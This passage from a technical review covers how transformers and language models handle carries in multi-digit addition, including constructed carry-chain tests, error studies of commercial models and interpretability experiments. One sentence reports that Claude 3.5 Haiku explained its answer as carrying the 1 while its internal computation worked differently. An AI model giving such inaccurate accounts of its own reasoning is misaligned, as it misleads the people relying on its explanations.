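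The result depended on the architecture as well as the layout. Wei gave the same grid to transformers and to Mamba, a network that reads its input in sequence. These models learned single steps perfectly but failed on larger grids when they had to apply the step repeatedly. Wei acknowledges this and treats the layout and the architecture as a single choice. The setup also makes the task much easier, because the grid already contains the partial products and training supplies the correct next state at every step.

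More importantly, the grid still has a carry chain. It handles longer carries by running for more steps, and the 4,096-bit products took 4,106 steps. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't add steps within one forward pass. However, Wei is right that much of the difficulty comes from how the numbers are represented. Shared position labels and separators both change the layout, and they produced some of the largest gains in this section.

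### Should something else do the adding?

*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (Wei, 2026) describes a network with 99 parameters that learns a local rule for adding binary numbers and repeats it until nothing changes. After 24 seconds of training on 16-bit numbers, the network got every test sum right at up to a million bits, far beyond the range of any trained transformer described here. The tests included sums with the longest possible carry. A random million-bit sum took 22 steps, and the worst case took 1,000,001.

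The paper's results are more convincing than its explanation, which is that a carry must move one bit at a time, making attention across the whole input unsuitable. The carry operator is associative, so prefix doubling can cover more than a million columns in 20 levels. Transformers can therefore represent a much faster method than the one Wei's network uses. The evidence against them is that training often fails to find this method.

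Other proposals keep attention and add a part suited to carrying. Liu argues that softmax attention is poor at simple local operations and suggests combining it with short convolutions, which mix each position with its near neighbours. *Rational Transductors* (2026) adds a finite-state component, which can store the carry as it moves along the number. The resulting model was trained on numbers of 10 to 40 digits and tested on up to 1,000. It learned the exact carry rule, while an ordinary two-layer transformer scored 0 percent at 100 digits. However, the experiment used no position encodings, so the ordinary transformer lacked something that had helped other networks add numbers of 100 digits or more.

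There is a strong case for using a repeated local rule in a system that only has to add. Wei proposes it as a separate component for exact reasoning, not as a replacement for transformers in language, where attention is good at connecting distant words. A language model that has to add in the middle of a text would still need to recognise the sum, pass the digits to the component in the right columns and copy the answer back.

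## Testing with constructed carry chains

Anyone who relies on a model to do addition needs to know which carry chains it can handle, regardless of how it learned to add. Random sums contain too few long chains to show this.

### What random sums leave out

With column probabilities of 0.45 for generate and 0.1 for propagate, a test set of *N* random sums of *n*-digit numbers contains, on average,

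N × (n − L) × 0.45 × 0.1ᴸ

cases in which a carry crosses at least *L* propagate columns. For 10,000 ten-digit sums and *L* = 5, that is 10,000 × 5 × 0.45 × 0.00001 = 0.225, or about 0.2 of a case. The formula also gives the size of test set needed to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one such case, which requires an expected number of about 3:

| Chain length at least | Expected in 10,000 random ten-digit sums | Random sums needed for a 95% chance of one case |
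|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31.5 | 950 |
| 5 | 0.225 | 133,000 |
| 7 | 0.00135 | 22 million |
| 9 | 0.0000045 | 6.7 billion |

A single test case with a long carry chain can't show whether a model always fails on such chains or only sometimes. Testing on longer random numbers helps only a little, because the longest carry chain in a random sum grows slowly with the number of digits.

Withholding random sums from the training data doesn't make a test harder. Shintani checked this with a simple program that memorises column rules (two digits and an incoming carry give one digit and an outgoing carry) and applies only the rules that appeared in its training data. On two-digit addition, the program got every withheld sum right when a random fifth of the sums were withheld, but none right when Shintani instead withheld the sums with sustained carries.

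The ten edge cases in Papailiopoulos's contest can expose a model that fails on the longest chain, but they can't show the length at which failures begin.

### Building the test set

A better test set varies four things separately: the length of the chain, its position, the length of the numbers and the number of close carries. A *close carry* is a column whose total, including any incoming carry, is 9 or 10, so an error of 1 could change the outgoing carry. Every propagate column is a close carry, since its total is 9 without an incoming carry and 10 with one. A chain of length 12 therefore contains at least 12 close carries. Unless the sums with short chains have extra close carries elsewhere, the test can't show whether errors come from the length of the chain or the number of close carries.

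Each sum can be built like the long-chain training sums, but with the other columns controlled too:

1. Choose the column where the chain starts and give it two digits that sum to 10. Make the column below it sum to 7 or less.
2. Give each of the next *L* columns a random pair of digits that sums to 9.
3. Make the column above the chain sum to 7 or less, or to 11 or more, so that its total is never 9 or 10. If the chain reaches the top of the number, leave this column out.
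4. Add isolated close carries until the sum has the required number. Each is a column that sums to 9 or 10 with a column of 7 or less on either side.
5. Fill the remaining columns with pairs that sum to 7 or less.

As with training data, every sum needs a twin in which the chain never begins. Lowering one digit of the starting column by 1 is enough, since the column's total falls from 10 to 9:

34625862 + 21374143 = 56000005

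34625862 + 21374133 = 55999995

The chain here has length 4 and starts in the tens column. Both sums have five close carries, but their answers differ in six of the eight digits.

The model should get credit for a pair only if it answers both twins correctly. Suppose a model can follow a carry for eight columns and treats longer runs as having no carry. On those longer runs, it will get only the twin without a carry right, so it will score 50 percent on single sums but 0 percent on pairs.

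One possible set of values, with 500 pairs for each, is:

| What varies | Values | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain length | 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 | 64 digits, 25 close carries |
| Close carries | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 64 digits, chain length 4 |
| Chain position | every starting column | 64 digits, chain length 4, 5 close carries |
| Number length | every length from 10 to 64 | chain length 4, 5 close carries |

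If a model gets all 500 pairs right, its true failure rate on such pairs is below about 0.6 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

The chain's position and length need to change one column at a time because a token can cover several columns. In a model with three-digit tokens, a run of three propagate columns fills a whole token in one position out of three. In the other positions it straddles two tokens, and neither token column sums to 999. The same decimal chain can therefore be a different problem for the model depending on where it starts. Some of the sums should also have operands of different lengths, since the operands' tokens may not line up.

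*The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) used a similar design for 32-digit addition, with 10,000 random sums and 500 constructed sums for each minimum run length. Some of those runs had 12 or more columns. Fewer than one in ten million random test sets of that size would contain a carry chain that long. However, the paper measures runs of columns that sum to 9 whether or not a carry enters them. Anyone using this measure should report the two cases separately, because missing a carry and adding one that isn't there are different errors.

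The random digits in step 2 also keep the test from relying on famous sums. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) searched the public post-training data of the open language model Olmo 3 for the sums in a test set. Of the 98 distinct four-digit sums, only 9999 + 1 = 10000 appeared.

### Long sums in commercial models

The broadest test of commercial language models on long sums used random numbers. In *AI-rithmetic* (Google, February 2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of equal-length numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits. They sent all 10,000 sums to each model with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer."

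The researchers graded leniently by removing commas and comparing the correct sum with the closest string of digits in the response, so a model that gave both a right and a wrong answer still got credit. Even so, accuracy fell well below 100 percent as the numbers grew, though some models did better at certain lengths than at shorter ones. Most of the models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

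The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually computed the sum with a short Python script. Its remaining errors occurred when it didn't run any code or copied the result incorrectly.

Bie and colleagues identified two common kinds of error. One is *misalignment*, in which the answer begins with at least the first six digits of the sum obtained by shifting one number up to ten places before adding. For 555555 + 123456, shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5679006, so an answer beginning 567900 counts as misaligned. A random answer would match one of these shifted sums about 0.002 percent of the time.

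In a *close carry* error, the first wrong digit from the left is off by 1 in the direction that a mistaken carry would cause. It is too large when the column to its right has a total of 9, or too small when that total is 10. These two kinds covered most of the errors of every model in this table:

| Model | Errors that were misalignments or close carries | Digits per token | Most common misalignment |
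|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 | shifts in both directions |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place |

The percentages are shares of each model's errors, not error rates. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were misalignments. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 1.5 times as long as the correct answer and sometimes ran to thousands of digits.

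GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so a nine-digit number becomes three full tokens, while a ten-digit number ends with a single-digit token. Misalignment errors in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 followed the same three-digit cycle, and a shift of three places is exactly one full token. The models with one token per digit had no such cycle, which is good evidence that uneven token lengths cause some of the misalignments. But those models made more misalignment errors overall, so splitting numbers into single digits doesn't solve the problem.

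The paper describes the models as frontier reasoning models but gives no reasoning effort or thinking budget, and its prompt asked for only the answer. The results therefore can't show what each model can do in a single forward pass, or how much written steps would help. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures shouldn't be used as error rates for models in use in December 2026.

### Independent slips

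Bie and colleagues propose a simple explanation for the close carry errors. The model gets every other column right, but at each close carry it makes a mistake with probability *p*, whatever happened at the others. With *c* close carries, the chance of a correct answer is

(1 − p)ᶜ.

If the chance *p* of getting a close carry wrong is 0.02, the chance of getting all of them right is 90 percent for a sum with 5 close carries, 74 percent (0.98¹⁵) for one with 15, and 55 percent for one with 30. About one random column in five is a close carry, so a typical sum with 15 of them has about 75 digits.

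To test this, the researchers took sums with exactly 15 close carries and left out answers with other kinds of error. They chose *p* for each model to match its overall error rate, then counted how many close carries the model got right before its first mistake. If mistakes are independent, the probability of getting exactly *i* right before the first mistake is p(1 − p)ⁱ. The counts often matched this closely, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry, perhaps because they are better at the lowest digits in general.

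The test is weaker when *p* is small. At *p* = 0.02, the predicted chance of a first mistake falls only from 2.0 percent at the first close carry to 1.5 percent at the fifteenth, so almost any process that spreads mistakes evenly along the number would also fit. Comparing sums with 5, 15 and 30 close carries would test the formula much more directly.

### Telling the causes apart

Constructed sums can separate a limit on chain length from independent slips, because the two predict different results when the number of close carries stays fixed. Take a model that can follow a carry for at most eight columns and another that makes independent slips with *p* = 0.02. They should get these shares of twin pairs right:

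| | Chain 2, 15 close carries | Chain 6, 15 close carries | Chain 14, 15 close carries | Chain 2, 30 close carries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of eight columns | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Independent slips | 55% | 55% | 55% | 30% |

A chain limit makes accuracy drop suddenly at a particular run length, while independent slips make it decline gradually as close carries accumulate. Misalignment depends on the numbers' length and token boundaries, and usually makes many digits wrong at once.

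A fourth possible pattern is that accuracy rises with chain length. This could happen in models that write the leading digit first, because they can infer the rest of a chain from its first digit. Fourteen close carries in one chain would then give the model fewer chances to make an error than fourteen isolated ones.

The Google data clearly support misalignment linked to tokens and are broadly consistent with independent slips, but they include too few long chains to reveal a limit on them. Summed over all 100 lengths, the formula at the start of this section gives about 214 chains of length 3 or more in the 10,000 sums, but only two of length 5 or more. A model that failed on every chain that long would have lost about two answers.

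The same count does rule out long chains as the main cause of the close carry errors. Each model received about 440 runs of three or more propagate columns, including runs that no carry enters. Even if all seven models had failed on every run, those failures would explain only about 3,000 of the 9,890 answers with a close carry error.

The study also doesn't show what goes wrong at a close carry, because its column totals include the incoming carry. A total of 9 can come from digits that sum to 9 with no carry, or from digits that sum to 8 with one. In the second case, the column can't send out a carry whatever happens below it, so there is no chain to follow. The column probabilities imply that about 53 percent of close carries are propagate columns. In the rest, the two digits alone determine the outgoing carry. A model that looks only one column ahead, as Baeumel and colleagues found Mistral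 7B and Gemma 7B do, would make mistakes only at the propagate columns, while a model that estimates column totals imprecisely would make them at both kinds. Sorting the existing errors by digit sum would distinguish these explanations.

### Models that think before answering

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, usually on 200 sums at each length. They enabled thinking, so the models could write out reasoning before they answered. Accuracy still fell as the numbers got longer, and it did not fit a formula that assumes an independent chance of error at each output digit.

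Raju and Netrapalli propose that small errors in attention add up and produce a wrong digit only when their total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters: *r*, a noise rate, and *q*, roughly the number of plausible wrong answers competing with the right one. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rn²)),

where *n* is the number of digits. For DeepSeek R1 on addition, they estimated *r* at 0.0039 and *q* at 2.33. The first row below uses the simplified formula with *r* = 0.004, and the second uses independent slips that give the same accuracy at ten digits:

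| Digits | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulating errors | over 99.9% | 92% | 46% | 14% |
| Independent slips | 96% | 92% | 84% | 71% |

When errors accumulate, accuracy stays almost perfect for short numbers and then falls quickly for longer ones. In a test that varied only number length, this drop could easily be mistaken for a limit on chain length.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Bie and colleagues left misalignments out of their test of independence and kept the number of close carries fixed, while Raju and Netrapalli counted all errors and varied the length. Slips could be independent within a sum and still become more likely as sums get longer. Neither group sorted its results by chain length.

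The accumulating-error formula worked for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors on ordinary addition were erratic. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Gemini 2.5 Pro used different methods for different lengths. When they gave it a fixed procedure to follow, its accuracy fitted the formula. A tester therefore can't assume that a model that succeeds at 20 and 40 digits will also succeed at 30.

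### Constructed tests so far

*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) tested three small transformers on sums designed to be unusual. The models had been trained to add two, three and four numbers respectively, each of up to three digits, and to write the units digit first. All three scored above 97 percent on ordinary test sums.

| Test set | Two numbers | Three numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
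| "Hard carry" | 99.99% | 99.48% | 95.17% |
| Total within 2 of a multiple of 1,000 | 98.03% | 97.22% | 95.25% |

The hard-carry set contains few chains. Every column must send out the largest possible carry, as in 999 + 999 = 1998, where each column generates its own carry. If the researchers drew these sums uniformly, only about 30 percent of the two-number cases have a propagate column, and about 3 percent have a chain of length 2, the longest that three digits allow. The 99.99 percent score still shows that the model handles most of those chains.

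Totals near 1,000 are a more direct test. Two numbers that add up to 1,000 usually have digits that sum to 10 in the units and 9 in the tens and hundreds, which is a chain of length 2. Two that add up to 999 usually have digits that sum to 9 in every column, with no carry. On these two kinds of sum, the two-number model's error rate was about 200 times as high as on the hard-carry set. The researchers drew each output token at random from the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one, so some of the errors may be due to chance. A carry test should take the most likely token, or repeat each sum several times.

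Dalton's November 2026 study tested a general language model on carry chains. It used three versions of Olmo 3 7B from successive stages of post-training, and 128 sums of each length (two, four and six digits). Half the sums were random, with a balanced number of carries. The rest were divided equally among four types: no carry, one isolated carry, a carry through every column, and "distractors", whose digits suggest a carry but form no long chain.

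The full-length chains were the easiest type, with accuracy between 96.8 and 100 percent depending on the version. The distractors were the hardest, at 65.6 to 73.8 percent. Within each number length, accuracy did not fall steadily as chains got longer.

These results are evidence against a simple chain limit at these lengths, but the long-chain score is less impressive than it appears. Only 98 of the 128 sums at each length were distinct. Random six-digit sums almost never repeat, so nearly all the six-digit repeats must be among the 64 constructed sums. The set also included 9999 + 1, so the high score may depend on a few memorable cases. Dalton suggests that the long-chain problems were easier because they were less varied.

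The scores also leave out responses that reached the 2,048-token limit without finishing. The final version of the model finished only 63 of the 128 six-digit problems both with and without written reasoning. Its 72.8 percent accuracy at six digits therefore overstates how often a user would get a correct answer. A carry test should report unfinished responses separately and include them in the total.

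The final version of the model was much less accurate when the format changed. It scored 85.9 percent in ordinary notation, 56.9 percent when it had to write the units digit first, and 56.3 percent when the prompt put a vertical bar between digits. The three conditions used different sums, so the comparison isn't exact. Both changes have helped small models trained to use them, but this model had mostly learned ordinary notation. A tester should use the notation that will be used in practice, even if another one makes the carries easier to compute.

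## Finding the carry mechanism inside a trained model

Testing a model on constructed sums can show that it resolves carry chains of up to 24 columns, but not whether it can resolve a chain of 25. That depends on how the network finds the carry. A place-value comparison eventually runs out of precision, for example, while a model that writes the units digit first and correctly uses the digits it has already written can follow a chain of any length. To tell such methods apart, researchers look for the parts of the network that handle carries, then alter those parts and check whether the answer changes as expected.

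### Forty-six small adders

Quirke and colleagues have studied the carry mechanism in addition most thoroughly. The July 2026 revision of their paper covers 46 small transformers: 16 that add, 7 that subtract and 23 that do both. Most have two or three layers. The models write the leading digit of the answer first, so they have to resolve the longest carry chains in a single forward pass. Edge cases made up 60 percent of the training data. For addition, the researchers created them by changing digits in one number so that randomly chosen columns summed to 9.

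Each model then answered a million questions, and 29 made fewer than ten mistakes on each operation they had learned. These were 13 addition models, 14 mixed models and 2 subtraction models, working with numbers of up to 13 digits. If the questions were random, this score is weak evidence about long chains. A million random ten-digit sums contain only about two chains of length 6 or more, so a model could fail on every one and still make fewer than ten mistakes. Evidence about long chains has to come from specific cases, such as 5555555555 + 4444444448 = 10000000003, and from the models' internals.

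The researchers worked out a rule from those internals. Each column has the value 1 if it generates a carry, 0 if it kills one, and U, for "uncertain", if it propagates one. The rule for merging blocks of columns is the same as the carry operator. A units column that sums to 9 counts as 0.

For one five-digit model, the paper lists the values in the order in which the digits arrive. Here they are for two sums that differ in the last digit:

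| Value | Position where it appears | 55555 + 44445 | 55555 + 44444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds column | second number's hundreds digit | U | U |
| Tens column | second number's tens digit | U | U |
| Tens and units merged | second number's units digit | 1 | 0 |
| Thousands to units merged | equals sign | 1 | 0 |
| All five columns merged | equals sign | 1 | 0 |
| First digit of the answer | equals sign | 1 | 0 |

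### Locating candidate parts

Quirke and colleagues treat each attention head and each feed-forward block, at each token position, as a separate *node*. The easiest way to narrow down the nodes is to look at *attention patterns*, which show the positions each head copies from. A head that determines the state of the hundreds column must attend to both hundreds digits, so it can't do this before the second one appears. The researchers' search program turns such requirements into constraints (more than 30 for their six-digit model) and keeps only the nodes that satisfy them. However, a head can attend to the right digits and still produce output that no later layer uses.

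*Ablation* tests whether a node matters by replacing its output with zeros, or with its average over many sums, and checking which answers go wrong. In one five-digit model, ablating a single head at the second number's units digit affected the top four digits of the six-digit answer but not the tens or units. This is consistent with the head supplying the carry out of the tens column, which can only affect the hundreds digit and above.

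*Principal component analysis* helps show what a node's output represents. It finds the directions in which the output vectors vary most, so thousands of them can be plotted in two dimensions. When Quirke and colleagues coloured each point by the state of the column, the heads responsible for column states showed three separate clusters. The shapes of the clusters differed between heads, and the plots for some other heads were consistent with either two values or three. Satariyan and colleagues used similar plots for their multiplication transformer, where an incoming carry can take many values. The carries lay around a ring, and problems with more carries covered more of it.

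A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of the network's activations. Quirke and colleagues used probes to find where the fully resolved carry becomes available. Under their rule, every carry is settled by the time the model reads the equals sign, but the probes could detect the resolved carry only later, at the positions where the model writes the answer. The delay was two tokens in five- and six-digit models and three in eight-digit models. Each column's own carry was available much earlier, as soon as both of its digits had appeared.

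A probe can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it. This is a bigger problem than usual for carries because the probe can do the addition itself. If the activation vector stores both digits of a column, a probe can test whether they sum to at least 10. With weights that match place value, it could even make this kind of comparison across the whole number. A successful carry probe is therefore weak evidence that the network computed the carry wherever the input digits are still available.

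### Changing one carry at a time

*Activation patching* tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher runs the model on two sums, copies a node's output from one run into the other, and lets the patched run continue. For example, the two sums could be 2555 + 3445 = 6000 and 2555 + 3444 = 5999. If a node passes the carry to the thousands column, copying its output from the second run into the first should change the leading 6 to a 5.

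But almost any value copied from another sum might disturb the answer, so the experiment needs a *matched control*, such as 2556 + 3446 = 6002, which has different units digits but the same carries. Copying the node's output from this sum should leave the 6 unchanged. Quirke and colleagues ran this kind of test on four models, two for addition and two for both addition and subtraction. Changing only the column that decides the carry flipped exactly the answer digits it should affect, and the controls did not flip them.

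*Path patching* tests a single connection by changing what one node receives from another and leaving every other route unchanged. It showed that several heads deliver the same carry to the place where the model combines it with the column sum, and that no single head is necessary. The carry comes from nodes at the end of the question. The equals sign also holds the carry, but the model doesn't get it from there.

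The researchers then moved the carry input gradually from its "no carry" value to its "carry" value. The output switched suddenly, both in the models that add 5-, 6-, 8-, 10- and 13-digit numbers and in the mixed models. The network therefore rounds the carry to 0 or 1 before using it, which keeps small errors in attention from reaching the answer.

The last step is to test whether the located parts are enough on their own. In a five-digit addition model, the researchers kept 48 of the 152 nodes and replaced the output of every other node with its average. The model retained 0.94 of its original accuracy. When they instead filled the other nodes with values from unrelated sums, a harsher test, it retained 0.62. With a random set of 48 nodes, it retained 0.00 under either method. The 48 located nodes therefore contain most of the mechanism, but the drop to 0.62 shows that the remaining nodes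 can still affect the answer when they hold the wrong information.

A sufficiency test also needs to include long chains. Only about 1.4 percent of random five-digit sums contain a chain of length 2 or more, so if the test used random sums, the missing 6 percent could include all of them. Testing pairs constructed for each chain length separately would show whether it does.

The automated search found the same skeleton in all 27 accurate addition and mixed models, with every required job at a permitted position. The head that did each job varied from model to model. The search and ablation covered all 27 models, but the evidence that they use the skeleton comes from patching, which covered only the four.

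### How two layers could resolve thirteen columns

These models follow the same rule as a prefix adder, but their layers can't be arranged like a prefix adder's. Merging 13 columns in pairs takes four levels, plus a layer to pair the digits, but the addition models have only two layers. The extra positions at the equals sign and the answer's plus sign don't add sequential steps, for the same reason that pause tokens don't. So each layer must combine several columns at once, as flat lookahead does.

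This also means the paper's list of values can't be an exact description of how the model's components connect. In the list, a first-layer head at the equals sign merges values that other first-layer nodes produced, but a first-layer head can read only the original token vectors. Either the head recomputes those values from the digits, or the merging happens in the second layer, which fits the late appearance of the resolved carry.

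Two methods from the hand-built designs could work in so few layers: direct lookup, in which a head finds the nearest column that doesn't propagate a carry, and place-value comparison. Quirke and colleagues did not establish that any single head selects the deciding column, but they found that activations with and without a carry lie closer together in models for 10 to 13 digits. They consider this consistent with a place-value code, in which more columns share the same range of values and a distant carry makes a smaller difference.

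That would be important if true, because precision limits a place-value code. But the evidence came from linear probes, and a probe that does its own place-value comparison would show the same shrinking gap whatever the network does. A better test would keep the numbers the same length and vary the distance to the generate column. If the network uses a place-value code, the change at the combining node should shrink by a constant factor with each extra column, until the rounding step hides it. If the network uses a direct lookup, the change should stay about the same until the lookup fails.

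### A two-layer encoder

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found a similar division of work in a different kind of network, the *encoder*, which has no causal mask, so every position can attend to every other. The models produced all the answer digits at once. Six two-layer models learned to add three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000, all with perfect accuracy.

In the first layer, attention pairs the digits, and the feed-forward block separates columns that sum to 10 or more from the rest and also distinguishes sums of 9. The second layer's attention brings in information from the column to the right, mainly through one head that Kruthoff calls the *decision head*. The final feed-forward block then adds the carried 1.

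Kruthoff showed this by ablating each part and checking whether the wrong digits were off by exactly 1. The results for the hundreds digit, averaged over the six networks, were:

| Type of sum | Correct without the decision head | Correct without the final feed-forward block |
|---|---|---|
| No carries | 52% | 90% |
| Carry from the tens only | 100% | 14% |
| Carry from the units through the tens | 100% | 12% |

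Every wrong digit was off by 1. Without the decision head, the networks still added the 1 wherever they should, but also added it to about half of the sums that had no carry. Without the feed-forward block, they usually left out the 1. The two parts therefore do separate jobs, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

Kruthoff compares the network to a *full adder*, the circuit that handles one column of a ripple-carry adder. The first layer adds the two digits, attention brings in information from the neighbouring column, and the last block adds the incoming carry. The comparison works for a single column, but it doesn't show that carries ripple, because with totals below 1,000 the longest possible chain has length 1. A four-digit network with the same structure also reached perfect accuracy on a task where the longest chain has length 2. If its first layer only pairs digits, the second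 has to take in more than one lower column at a time, as a carry-lookahead adder does.

Another experiment shows that a model can attend to the right digits without adding them correctly. Kruthoff trained a network on three-digit sums, with room in its input for six digits. Halfway through training, its attention heads paired the digits correctly in all six columns, but it got only about 20 percent of six-digit sums right. By the end, the attention patterns in the columns unused in training had deteriorated, and accuracy on six-digit sums was 2 percent. Adding 100 six-digit sums to the training data raised that final accuracy to 93 percent.

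### Parts that cover for each other

Ablating one node at a time can miss a mechanism. In Kruthoff's three-layer networks, removing any single head from the last two layers had no significant effect. But when Kruthoff removed all of the second layer's attention together with one head in the final layer, some networks again began adding 1 to sums with no carry.

Quirke and colleagues had the same problem with subtraction, where a *borrow* passes through columns with equal digits much as a carry passes through columns that sum to 9. Keeping only the mapped nodes in a six-digit mixed model preserved 0.89 of its accuracy on addition. On subtraction it preserved about 0.5 for positive answers and 0.37 for negative ones. The map had left out a group of last-layer heads that deliver the borrow, because ablating any one of them had almost no effect.

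Restoring about ten of these nodes brought subtraction back to at least 0.94. Adding random nodes instead made little difference until there were about 80. Patching the whole group changed the answer digit every time, while the matched control never did. In the eight-digit mixed model, a single head delivered the borrow, so a map of one model is only a rough guide to another, even when both follow the same rule. The difference in effect between removing one node and removing a whole class widened as the numbers got longer, which makes single-node ablation least reliable for the longest chains.

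### Large pretrained models

Kruthoff also looked at three language models with seven billion parameters each. One of them, Llemma, got 87 percent of four-digit sums right, and removing two heads that pair digits cut this to 30 percent. In one of its later layers, the feed-forward block regrouped the activations by whether the digit needed a carry. This resembles what happens in the small networks, but Kruthoff calls the evidence only suggestive.

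Other studies found methods with no obvious carry step. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds using two parallel paths. One estimates the answer and the other finds its exact last digit. For 36 + 59, an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5 give 95. No separate carry step is needed if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. That allows an error of about 5 percent for a total near 100, but only 0.05 percent for a total near 10,000. When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the 1, so its explanation can't replace an examination of its internal computation.

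Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the inputs or the result. One neuron they describe makes answers such as 5, 05 and 005 more likely. Others respond to results in a certain range, or with a certain remainder when divided by 5. Enough of these neurons together can pick out one answer. A neuron that responds to the finished result already takes any carry into account, so this explanation doesn't need a neuron for the carry itself.

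*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argues that models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by combining rotations. In one of the models studied, feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the representation of the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. On a circle with 100 steps, 27 is at 97.2 degrees and 64 is at 230.4 degrees, and these add up to 327.6 degrees, the position of 91. Rotation handles the carry automatically, but neighbouring answers are only 3.6 degrees apart. A circle for four-digit numbers would need a hundred times the precision, so this method has the same weakness as place-value comparison.

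*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) traces part of Llama 3.1 8B's arithmetic to 28 neurons in the feed-forward block of layer 18. When the researchers switched off every other neuron in that block, accuracy on addition fell only from 95 to 86 percent, and most of the errors were on larger numbers. The test left every other layer intact, so it shows that these neurons account for most of what the block contributes to addition, but not that they resolve carries.

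### Do the digits share a carry?

Llama 3 8B writes a three-digit answer as one token, so it has to compute all three digits in the same forward pass. Baeumel and colleagues found that it uses largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. Copying the activations of the units group from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer to 573, and replacements like this worked as intended in 51 percent of cases. Together, the groups made up an average of about 60 percent of the feed-forward neurons in a layer.

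They then copied the units group from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units generate a carry. If that group also passed the carry on, the answer would have become 582. Instead, the model's answer shifted mainly towards 572, which has the new units digit but no carry into the tens. Copying the tens group from a sum with a carry into the hundreds had the same effect. These neurons therefore don't behave like a ripple adder, in which each column's circuit sends a carry to the next.

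The experiment can't show whether the tens group gets its carry directly from the original digits, as in carry-lookahead, or from another part of the network. The researchers also chose the neurons using only sums without carries, so they could easily have missed neurons that become active when there is a carry. Their finding is strong evidence that the digits have separate circuits, but it doesn't identify the carry mechanism.

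Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristic neurons may belong to these circuits. In a small sample, a neuron that responded to even results was in the units group, and one that responded to results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. If the heuristic neurons do belong to these circuits, the two accounts describe the same mechanism at different scales.

### A noisy place-value sum

In *The Shape of Addition*, the most detailed 2026 study of carries in a pretrained model, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers, and examined its final layer as it wrote each digit. They propose that the model estimates a continuous *carry potential* and rounds it down to get the carry. The potential is the sum of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the sum of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. The proposed mechanism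 is the place-value comparison from the hand-built designs, with noise added.

The model's off-by-one errors fit this idea well. They were most common when the true potential was close to a whole number and rare when it was halfway between two. The best fit gave noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Probes recovered the column sum's last digit 98.6 percent of the time and the incoming carry 96.8 percent of the time.

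Wen and colleagues also rebuilt the answer digits from the two probes, and 86.7 percent were correct. Using the true carry instead of the probed one raised this to 96.0 percent, while using the true column sum raised it only to 90.5 percent, so the carry probe caused more of the errors.

If the same noise applied to sums of two numbers, even short chains would cause many carry errors. The error rates here are an original calculation from their formula. A single propagate column just below the digit puts the potential between 0.9 and 1.1, which is close enough to 1 that the carry would be wrong at least 2 percent of the time. Two in a row put it between 0.99 and 1.01, which raises the error rate to at least 42 percent. The formula doesn't account for the model using digits it has already written, which could prevent some of these errors.

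The errors alone don't prove that the model computes this sum, because a model that looks only one or two columns ahead would also make most of its mistakes near the threshold. Wen and colleagues changed the output by pushing activations towards those of sums with a larger carry. But they did this in the final layer, where those activations also belong to sums with a higher answer digit, so the push would raise that digit even if the model had no carry variable. They acknowledge that they have not located the circuit.

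Timing could provide better evidence. In *NCPU*, Zhechev and Walas (2026) trained grids of cells that update using only their neighbours. The grids learned to add binary numbers by passing a carry along like a wave, and each extra bit in the chain delayed the result by about 3.5 steps, as a ripple adder should. The equivalent test in a language model would be to find the first layer where patching the carry changes the answer, for chains of different lengths. That layer should move later by a fixed amount per column if the model uses ripple, by a fixed amount each time the chain doubles if it uses prefix doubling, and not at all if it uses lookahead.

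### A carry feature the model doesn't need

Even patching can seem to reveal a mechanism that isn't there. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for a feature that represents the carry in two-digit sums. In their test, the model is given 27 + 64, and they replace the candidate feature's value with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry. If the feature really represents the carry, the answer should drop from 91 to 81.

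The method was *distributed alignment search*, which learns a direction in the activations whose value can be swapped between two runs. The standard version, which only rotates the activations, could not find a carry variable. A slightly more flexible version found one that worked well under patching. By the usual standard, this would show that the model has such a variable and uses it.

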